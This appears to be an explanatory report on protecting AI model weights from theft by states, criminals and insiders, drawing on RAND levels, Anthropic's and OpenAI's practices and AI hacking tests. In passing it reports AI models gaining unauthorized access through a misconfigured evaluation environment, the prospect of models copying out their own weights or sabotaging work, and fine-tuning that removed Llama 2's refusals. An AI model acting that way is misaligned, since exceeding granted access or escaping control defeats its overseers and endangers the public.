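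A delayed response can have several causes, and each needs a different fix. If no alert arrives, the alert rule is broken or doesn't cover that system. If the alert goes unread, the rota needs another person. If an engineer reads it promptly but then spends three hours looking for somebody authorized to cut the connection, software won't fix the delay.

Anthropic does something similar on a larger scale. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company used simulated attacks to find controls it had overlooked. Its plans from October 2024, which are still online (Anthropic, 2026), included fake model weights as decoys and simulated attacks by insiders. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, Anthropic promised to rehearse its response to a security incident involving weights.

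### How measures decay

Exceptions are usually the first thing to go wrong. Each one has a reasonable justification, such as a researcher's conference deadline or a tool that can't yet work through the proxy. If the storage team grants three a week and never closes any, it will have 156 after a year, more than the 137 people with direct access. A growing number of open exceptions without an end date is the warning sign. If each one expires after 30 days, granting three a week leaves about 13 open at any time. When the same person has renewed an exception three times, the team should fix the tool.

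Money alone does not prevent exceptions and workarounds to security measures. When Anthropic described its new protections in 2025, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" first among its remaining work.

**The one maintainer leaves.** One of the ten writes the program that compares new folders with the inventory, runs it from their own account and then takes another job. Two weeks later the company closes the account and the program stops. A much earlier warning sign is that nobody else has changed the code or handled any of its alerts for six months.

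The remedy is to hand the program to the infrastructure team while its author is still there to answer questions. The author moves it to the team's own tools, writes a page of instructions and lets someone else make the next change. The ten lose some control, since the infrastructure team may later decide to drop the program. But a team with authority over the system can maintain the program for years, and a manager will find it harder to dismiss as the hobby of a few worriers. If the team refuses to take it, the program is probably too complicated and the ten should simplify it.

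**A launch deadline suspends the rule.** Two-person approval is slowing down the final copies before a model release, so a manager tells the storage team to turn it off until after the launch, and nobody turns it back on. The warning sign is a disabled rule with no return date. The storage team can set every suspension to expire after 72 hours unless the system owner renews it. A month before the launch, the team can also agree on a quick route for release copies, which gives engineers much less reason to ask for the rule to be turned off.

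Some postponements are sensible, and it helps to record them openly. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) says it postponed the first phase of one security project from 15 May to 30 September 2026. The project was to build a small prototype of a highly isolated research environment, and Anthropic postponed it because it had shifted the people to broader security improvements. By October it had built the prototype but had not focused on the matching physical controls, "in favor of other work". Outsiders know about these choices only because Anthropic published the dates and reasons. The ten can record the dates and reasons for their own postponements on an internal page.

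**People stop taking alerts seriously.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks, which kept those tasks in use for longer. A reviewer who closes every alert within seconds is a sign of this problem. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings. A small team can also slip in an occasional test alert that the reviewer should escalate.

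**New systems appear outside the controls.** Anthropic spent months hardening its systems in 2026 but, by its own account, left out evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. Its models then gained unauthorized access to real computers from another company's misconfigured evaluation environment. A team can check the inventory for systems that have never sent an event to the log, and repeat the search for copies of the weights every three months.

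The most durable remedy is to make the safe route the default. Researchers often start from a script that a colleague gave them. If the cluster team edits that script to request expiring access and call the model through the internal service, most new jobs will do both. The team can check this by measuring the share of new jobs that use the edited script. Anthropic applied the same principle when it set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone allows it.

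The ten should also retire measures that are no longer useful enough to keep, since each one uses up some of their colleagues' compliance budget. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a check of the company's training data against the principles it sets for its models. The check found nothing that other reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a later run again found nothing. Before dropping a check for this reason, a team should plant a sample that the check ought to catch, because a broken check would also find nothing.

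### Anthropic's safeguards and who sets them

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) alongside its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's levels differ from RAND's. To get temporary access to the weights, an employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic also introduced preliminary egress limits on the systems that hold weights. To set them up, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it said improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The ten can expect a similar benefit from their 30 days of measurements, even if they never get a cap.

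The full set had more than 100 controls, and 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision on whether the protections were good enough. They had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

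Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. The earlier policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. The policy counts insiders as sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. At the invented company, the standard would therefore not require protection against any of the 137 people with direct access. People disagree about whether Anthropic's standard covers the staff of its compute providers.

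Anthropic called the change minor and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and thought this more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its restrictions) than through theft. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to that risk. ASL-3 also addresses the danger from AI systems that can do research, but there Anthropic was more concerned about sabotage by the systems themselves.

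The argument about weapons is reasonable but incomplete, because a thief might take the model for commercial reasons and later lose control of it. The exclusion also makes it harder to claim protection against organized criminals, who often take over an employee's account. Critics suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet the old one in time. The dates fit that suspicion but don't prove it, and Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures.

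The standard left out insiders, though two-person approval hinders them too, and Anthropic promised further work on sophisticated insiders. But a company can decide what "secure" means as well as how much to spend on it. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them. A company can therefore come into compliance by adding a footnote, without reducing the count from 137 people to 20, so the ten should keep reporting their four numbers whatever standard the company says it meets.

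In version 3 of the policy, released that February, Anthropic (2026) separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept its ASL-3 security, which it said had proved feasible at reasonable cost. It put protection against states in its recommendations for the industry, because it thought one company might not be able to reach the highest levels of security alone. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments.

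Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they reacted badly to the change at first but warmed to it, mainly because Anthropic now publishes goals and regular risk reports. They preferred that the company be honest about its limits rather than make promises it would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4, and the company still described it as voluntary.

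Public goals can still help people inside a company. Anthropic says it publishes them partly as a "forcing function", to get departments that report to different managers to work together. An engineer who wants the storage team's help can point to a published goal with a deadline. A company with indifferent leaders may have no such goal, and asking an executive to announce one modest target could help more than asking for another security control.

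In April 2026, Anthropic showed what leaders can do when they want to improve security. Its security team began a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its old work. The results included fewer accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. The ten could ask a storage team for the same reduction, but they could not have paused work on any product.

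### OpenAI's changes in 2025

Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, recounts a report in The Information that OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team in 2025. The team's job was to keep secrets such as model weights from leaving the company. OpenAI confirmed the changes and said it needed them to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. It may have reorganized the team and given the work to others. The account doesn't make clear how many people were dismissed or what became of their duties, so it doesn't show whether the risk from insiders increased.

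The same year, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security considerably. According to the newspaper, the company limited which employees could know about sensitive projects, kept some of its technology on offline computers, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and blocked unapproved internet connections. OpenAI had reportedly sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025.

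Executives made the decision in both cases. They could remove specialist staff, and they could also impose rules on everyone that ten volunteers could never have persuaded their colleagues to accept. If the report about DeepSeek is right, a rival's success changed the executives' minds more than years of general warnings about theft had. Proposals that have failed to win support may therefore suddenly become popular, so it is useful to have one ready with its costs worked out.

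### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had written an internal memo the year before, warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its weights or key methods. He said he shared it with some colleagues and leaders, most of whom found it helpful. After what he described as a major security incident, he also sent it to a couple of board members. By his account, OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy about this, and human resources gave him a formal warning.

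OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the leak was a document of ideas about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He considered this normal practice at the company. He also said OpenAI had told him that the security memo was the reason it dismissed him instead of giving him another warning.

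An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security. The newspaper reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI said it had dealt with that breach and informed its board before Aschenbrenner joined.

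Both sides agree that he raised security concerns with the board and that OpenAI later dismissed him. They disagree about whether he was dismissed for raising those concerns, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell. Sharing a document with outsiders gave OpenAI a reason to dismiss him regardless of whether the memo was right, but OpenAI may also have had other reasons.

Nobody knows how often employees suffer for pressing their company about security. Successes, such as persuading a storage team to delete old permissions, go unreported, and people who lose their jobs may have reasons to keep quiet. One disputed dismissal is reason to take the risk seriously, but it gives almost no indication of how large the risk is.

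Formal protection for such employees varies. Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously, forbids retaliation, and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. In February 2026 the company added a way to ask informal questions about possible violations. It had also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. These rules help an employee who can name a broken commitment more than one who thinks the commitments are too weak, although Anthropic said it would also provide ways to raise concerns about the overall level of risk. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these protections work for an employee whose manager is annoyed.

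Much probably depends on what the ten ask for and whom they ask. Proposing to the storage team that unused permissions lapse after 90 days is ordinary engineering, but anyone who tells the board that the executives are failing at security is challenging the people who control their job, even when the criticism is justified. They should first find out which channels the company protects and get independent legal advice, and they should keep internal documents inside the company unless the law or the company permits sharing them.

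## How far these measures fall short of state-level security

Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo was about theft by foreign states, and the measures available to the ten concerned employees would probably not stop a state. After six months of work, the invented company has fewer people with access to its weights, a protected log, three alerts, and a cap on the data leaving its research cluster, all of which are parts of SL2 and SL3. A standard operation by leading state hackers (OC4) has about 100 people and a year to find what the company left unprotected.

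Besides their larger budgets, state hackers have collections of zero-days, software flaws the maker does not yet know about, which they use in many operations. RAND points out that this makes each new attack much cheaper for them than for someone starting from nothing. Of the 38 ways to steal weights on RAND's list, eight are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states.

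### From two security layers to eight

The table compares what the ten can arrange with some of RAND's requirements. The last column shows what a company would need to reach SL4 and SL5.

| Feature | The ten's package | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | What SL4 and SL5 need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent security layers | One, perhaps two on the research cluster | Two | Four | Eight | Money, executive authority |
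| Limits on outgoing data | Software cap on one cluster | Interfaces that make copying harder | Limits enforced by hardware | Strict limits on every transfer out of an isolated network | Money, changes to data centers |
| Weights in use | Ordinary servers | Restricted interfaces | Confidential computing, when available | Confidential computing | Money, suitable chips |
| Weights in storage | Fewer copies, on monitored servers | Central storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, protected against eavesdropping | Fully isolated network, except for copies in public use | New or rebuilt data centers |
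| Employees | Existing hiring checks | Insider-threat program | Stricter program, with occasional integrity tests | Supervised access for everyone | Executive authority, probably government help |
| Investors | No vetting | No vetting | Vetting of investors and others with influence | The same vetting | Executive authority |
| Hardware suppliers | Whoever the company already uses | Security-minded purchasing | Audited hardware | Only the company itself or extremely reliable suppliers | Money, probably government help |
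| Conflicts between security and other goals | Other goals usually win | No fixed rule | Preventing leaks comes first | Security comes before keeping the service running | Executive authority |

Security layers are independent if breaking through one does not help an attacker with the next. At the invented company, the storage team controls access to the files and the network team controls the cap on outgoing data. These two layers are not independent if the company's 18 cloud and account administrators can give themselves control of both, because an attacker would then need only one of their accounts.

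Suppose a state has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer. If the layers are independent, its chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that one flaw, perhaps in software that every layer uses, lets the state bypass them all. The figures become 33%, 16% and 10%. The last four layers would then add rather little, so a company that pays for eight also has to pay for different suppliers, software and people to make a shared flaw less likely.

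At SL4, RAND no longer accepts software or general-purpose hardware as protection at the most critical points. The cap on outgoing data, one of the ten measures, is software, so it would not meet this requirement.

Investors need vetting because they can influence the company without touching its computers. A large investor might ask for a tour, a technical briefing or a job for a trusted engineer. A storage team can't turn down an investor, and an executive who needs the money may find it hard to. RAND also wants the SL4 security team to have the power to avoid compromising security for the sake of others at the company, which is roughly the opposite of the ten's position.

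Some experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. The opposite view was that no system could ever significantly hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND's lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses, and no company can be sure that completing either list would keep a determined state out.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption stops protecting weights once a machine loads them to run the model. Confidential computing is a way for a chip to use the weights while keeping them hidden from the rest of the machine, including its administrators. It works roughly as follows:

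1. The developer sends the encrypted weights to the machine.
2. The chip sends back a report of its identity and the software it is running, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This is called attestation.
3. The developer's key server compares the report with a list of approved chips and software. If they match, it sends the decryption key to the chip.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its own protected memory and runs the model. It encrypts the results before the rest of the machine can read them.

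The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights. They thought it was feasible in the near term, but in mid-2024 RAND said it was not ready for production.

By 2026 some commercial AI chips offered part of this protection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, describes the remaining gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate component, a protected area in the computer's main processor, to isolate their memory and check their code. Commercial chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop, but a state could carry out such an attack if it got a technician into a data center.

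An attacker may also be able to steal weights by combining approved operations. One approved program might move a block of weights to a different part of memory, and another might send out the contents of that memory. Neither looks dangerous alone. The task force sees promise in a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the AI chip also checks the order of its tasks and does not need to trust the main processor. The alternative is to allow only programs verified not to leak data, separately or together. This avoids waiting for chip makers but may take more engineering work.

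If the company's chips already support confidential computing, the ten could ask the cluster team to try it on a few machines. Confidential computing would make it harder for a hacker or an administrator who controls the machine to read the weights, but it would not stop a researcher whose approved program is allowed to output them.

### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. SL5 is still not achievable, but there is now a fairly detailed plan for achieving it.

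The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025. Its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, data center operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* a year later. The web edition, updated on 4 June 2026, has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. These controls add to the US government's general catalog of security controls and cover only the work that companies must start years in advance.

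The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It thanks security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, though they do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

The design starts with a network that has no outside connection. The most important weights stay in separate "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because somebody must test and sign every program before it goes in. At a company where employees object to filling in a form, this rule alone would probably be enough to get the proposal rejected.

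The network also serves no outside customers. The draft's main use case is a company close to automating its AI research, which would use its most valuable model mostly for internal projects. This avoids one of RAND's hardest problems, protecting a model at SL5 while the public uses it. A company that also sold access to the same model would have to keep other copies on a connected network, and a state would target those copies.

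The draft's building requirements come from US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors, wireless devices stay outside, and shielding stops equipment from leaking information through radio signals. The racks that hold the most important weights need further shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion. A builder can plan for this before construction, but adding it to a data center already full of running chips may mean shutting down and rebuilding part of the site.

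Chip makers must design security features into a chip before production starts. A developer that asks for memory isolation after a chip goes on sale must wait for a later generation, and according to the draft, such features take years to develop. A small company may also have little influence over a chip maker whose products are in short supply.

**Staff.** The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorized people must always be present. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months. But the company can use only information that private employers may lawfully obtain, so the task force doubts that private vetting will be enough against a top-priority state operation. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart, a co-lead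 of the task force, said that government clearances were too slow for the industry, which also employs many people who are not US citizens. Companies therefore need a new arrangement with the government, which could take years to negotiate.

The draft leaves important problems open. Nobody has a reliable way to detect data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. It is also unclear whether encryption can protect long-distance links against a state. If it can't, companies may have to give up training a model across several sites, or learn to do it by carrying drives between the sites. The draft does not yet include measures specifically for AI models that try to steal their own weights, although it says many of the same defenses should help.

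The ten cannot start this work on their own, but if the company is planning a data center, they could ask the project's manager to get a quote for one shielded room. A quote doesn't commit anyone to building the room, and adding it after construction will cost much more.

### Trusting the compute provider

Many developers keep their weights in other companies' data centers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that weights cannot be more secure than the provider that hosts them. His argument concerns version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

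In that version, Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Customers in many parts of the world can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Habryka inferred that the weights are in many ordinary data centers. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a team to steal the weights, the team could alter access logs or have a new copy of the model load on a machine it had prepared. Habryka thought competent specialists with physical access to the machine could read the weights from its memory without too much difficulty. Anthropic had published a paper on how to make this harder, but most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centers.

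Habryka did not call the arrangement especially reckless. The complaint was that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models, including on cloud providers' systems, but could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later wrote in an email that the May 2025 change to the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

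Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said directly that the scenario was out of scope. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. At that stage Karnofsky worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and thought protecting against most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain the threat.

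The dispute over whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on who counts as an insider. The policy defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", and a data center technician may well have that access. Karnofsky also cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency and argued that people with authorized access pose a similar problem wherever they work.

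Habryka replied that nobody else who had been asked read the word that way. Habryka estimated that this reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Taken literally, it would also let Anthropic send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive without breaking the policy.

Habryka's reading seems more natural. The policy's list of attackers includes "internal employees", and RAND gives company employees as its example of insiders. RAND lists vendors with access to information separately, as part of the supply chain. Karnofsky was not confident in either reading and promised to argue for a clearer policy.

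The definition doesn't affect whether the weights are safe. Clinton's public answer was about Anthropic's controls, but those controls have to work on machines that someone else owns and can open. A determined executive at the provider could probably get around them unless confidential computing also resists physical attacks or the provider's own safeguards hold. If Clinton's later answer is right and the policy excludes such executives, Anthropic kept its promise without protecting the weights from them.

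Karnofsky has a better case on how likely a provider's leaders are to order a theft. An executive who stole a partner's model would risk prosecution and the loss of many other customers. Even Habryka estimated only about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year, and he compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. But a foreign state doesn't need an executive's approval to bribe or threaten a technician, who might never learn which government was paying. For state-level security, this seems a more serious danger than theft ordered by executives.

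The ten's company can be no safer than its cloud provider, and it is probably much less safe. Large cloud providers employ far more security staff than most of their customers, and RAND considers their ordinary data centers sufficient physical protection at SL2.

Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 1% through the provider and 10% through the company's own staff and accounts, and that the two are independent. The total risk is about 11%. If the company halves its own risk, the total falls to about 6%. If it cuts its own risk to 1%, the total is about 2%, and further work inside the company can remove at most half of that.

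The ten can ask whoever manages the provider's contract for a written list of the provider's jobs that come with physical or administrator access to the machines. They can also ask whether the newest model needs to be in every region. Removing it from a region is a business decision, but the public-service team may agree that nobody is using it in two or three of them.

### What leaves without the weights

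A state that cannot copy the weights may still steal the algorithmic insights behind them, and if it has AI companies of its own, it has the chips and engineers to use those insights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, compared with RAND's 38 ways to steal weights. Most of the ten's measures do nothing to prevent the theft of insights. A hundred lines of code take up about 8 kilobytes, so someone could send them out in a little over a minute even under RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, which is far stricter than the invented company's cap. The company's log deliberately leaves out chat messages, and no log records what engineers say in conversation outside work.

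The main defense is compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people can see a complete method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of insight security, matched to the same classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. The lowest two mostly extend ordinary good practice, such as letting people read only what their work requires. The third adds formal classification of secrets, separate network areas and controls on insiders. The highest two may require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures would take government support and years of preparation.

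Restricting access to research ideas would be much harder to introduce than restricting access to weights. Most researchers can work through an interface that hides the weights, but they need to know existing ideas to develop better ones. Thiergart thinks that the extreme compartmentalization common in US government programs would make AI companies unacceptably slow.

A training team can still take smaller steps, such as closing its design documents to people who left the project months ago and keeping its most valuable settings out of company-wide presentations. The framework does not specify which insights to protect, so a small team might reasonably choose the two or three that a rival would most want, because a list of 200 would lead to constant requests for access.

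### Which level companies have reached

No public record shows the level each AI company has reached. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, while a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. Some were still at a much lower level. Thiergart works with companies' security staff through the task force but presented this as a personal estimate.

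Two months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions to govern AI, stated that no company met SL3 but gave no evidence. The two estimates are compatible, since a company moving toward SL3 has not reached it.

Both are more than a year old and predate Anthropic's company-wide security effort of 2026. Anthropic's published account of that effort does not assign the company a RAND level, and a company can complete many new controls without moving up a level. For example, it might have hardware limits from SL4 and still fall short of SL2 because nobody can respond to an incident at night.

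A company whose leaders give security little attention is probably among those Thiergart placed lower. In a report to executives, the ten would be wise to list the missing measures rather than give a single level, because executives may remember "almost SL3" and forget the exceptions.

### Attacks are getting cheaper

AI reduces the people, time and money an attack requires, so a company can keep every control it had in 2024 and still become easier to break into.

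The British government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over simulated company networks, called "cyber ranges", without human help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended range. On 1 December the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

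| Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The AI Security Institute put the median cost at $168. At that price, the $10,000 budget of RAND's opportunistic professional (OC2) pays for about 60 attempts, and an amateur's $1,000 pays for almost six. The fictional company takes up to nine hours to respond to an alert, so the fastest run could have finished before anyone responded.

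The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security staff were watching, and a setup error gave the model more access at the start than intended. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with the model. A thief with the model's weights could remove them too, then use the stolen model to break into another company.

For a small team, the most important difference is that the test had no defenders. A model exploring an unfamiliar network may open a decoy file or read an unusual amount of data, and a company with alerts could then disconnect it. The test did not measure how well GPT-6.2 Astra would avoid detection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless told organizations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

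The security company Irregular had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. States still employ people who can do things these models can't, such as recruiting an employee of an AI company.

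Attackers who cannot get an unrestricted version of a leading model can use one that anybody may download. In tests by NIST, the US government's standards agency, the downloadable Chinese model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the AI Security Institute found that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. If that gap holds, a downloadable model could match the Zero Energy result by about the middle of 2027. The institute cautioned that its figures do not predict how soon downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

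The institute also estimates the length of the security tasks that leading models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over two years, the newer rate would produce about a 34-fold increase, compared with eightfold at the earlier rate. Buildings and chips that companies order now for SL5 will have to withstand the attacks that are possible in 2028 or 2029.

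Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before someone else does. The ten could ask the security team to run one against a test copy of the research cluster, with the cluster team's written agreement. Each attempt would cost only a few hundred dollars in computing. Fixing the flaws will take longer than finding them, and system owners may not have time for 50 fixes, so the ten should probably begin with flaws that could give an attacker access to the weights.

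States still successfully attack companies that have a strong reason to protect themselves. In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). The hackers took the money within minutes, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026).

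RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on its cyber operations. The Binance theft brought in about eight times the higher figure, enough to pay for 630 operations at the top of RAND's OC4 budget. The same group has attacked other exchanges, so a company can't assume a poor country lacks the money or patience to try again.

A model takes much longer to copy than the keys that control cryptocurrency, which are so small that a limit on outgoing data would not have slowed the thieves. But investigators can follow stolen coins as they move between accounts, and the FBI published a list of the hackers' addresses and asked exchanges to block them. If a state runs stolen weights on its own computers, outsiders may not be able to tell.

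Binance's early investigation pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, as Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The company later described months of preparation by the attackers, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Engineers at AI companies also receive messages from recruiters and use AI tools with access to internal systems. A hardware security key makes a stolen password useless, but a hacker who controls an engineer's laptop can wait for the engineer to log in and then use the open connection. Two-person approval would still block a bulk read of the weights, as long as the second person's laptop is not also compromised.

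## Whether partial protection is worth the effort

Since the ten concerned employees can't stop a capable state, a skeptical colleague may ask why they should protect the weights at all. The colleague's argument has three premises:

1. The thief who matters most is a capable state.
2. Cheap measures do not stop a capable state.
3. The ten have little time and goodwill to spend, and other safety work needs both.

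The colleague concludes that the ten should leave the weights alone until executives are willing to pay for real protection.

Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argues in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* that all the money and talent going into American AI will be wasted if China can steal the weights or the key methods. Hobbhahn, in *What's the short timeline plan?*, sets a minimum of SL4 by the time an AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company. Without it, a thief could take the model or the model could copy itself out, and most other safety work would have far less effect because nobody could guarantee that whoever runs the copy uses it. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, goes further and says that most of the benefits of security require SL5.

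In January 2025, Hobbhahn's median guess was that an AI would be able to replace a top researcher in 2027. If that is right, a company still working on SL2 has about a year to reach SL4, and it will almost certainly fail to do so in time, whatever the ten do.

But if Hobbhahn is right that theft makes other safety work much less effective, the ten also have less to gain from spending their time on that work instead. For example, monitoring the company's AI agents does nothing about a stolen copy on someone else's servers. A colleague who expects a state to steal the model should therefore either push for SL4 or choose safety work that would still help after a theft, which rules out many of the usual options.

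### Thieves who are not states

States are the hardest thieves to stop, but criminals and insiders also want the weights and could use most of the methods on RAND's list. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* describes securing an AI project as difficult "but not extraordinarily difficult" against ordinary criminals, and extremely difficult against a state. A small team can make more progress against criminals than against states.

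A thief without a state's resources can still make a stolen model dangerous. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research and helped build Anthropic's security team, described an experiment to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. Meta had put a lot of work into training its Llama 2 models to refuse harmful requests. Ladish and his colleagues generated examples of a model answering such requests, trained Llama 2 on them, and removed most of its refusals for a couple of hundred dollars. The model could still follow instructions. Llama 2 wasn't capable enough to be much help with serious crimes, but today's models are far more capable.

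Careless partners can cause the same problem. Ladish thought the 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA model was predictable, since Meta had given the weights to thousands of researchers. A leak like this also helps states, which can download the files like everyone else. A company that keeps track of which partners hold its weights therefore closes one route by which a state could get them without effort.

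The division between states and insiders is also less clear than the colleague suggests, because a state can take over an insider's account. If the ten reduce the number of those accounts, a state may have to use a more expensive method or try harder to reach someone who still has one.

Miles Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that imitating a model has limits, in response to people who doubt that guarding the weights is worthwhile when rivals have that option. Even if the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly on the output of OpenAI's o1, which nobody had conclusively shown, R1 still performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He expects some attackers will still want the original model.

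### What delay and detection are worth

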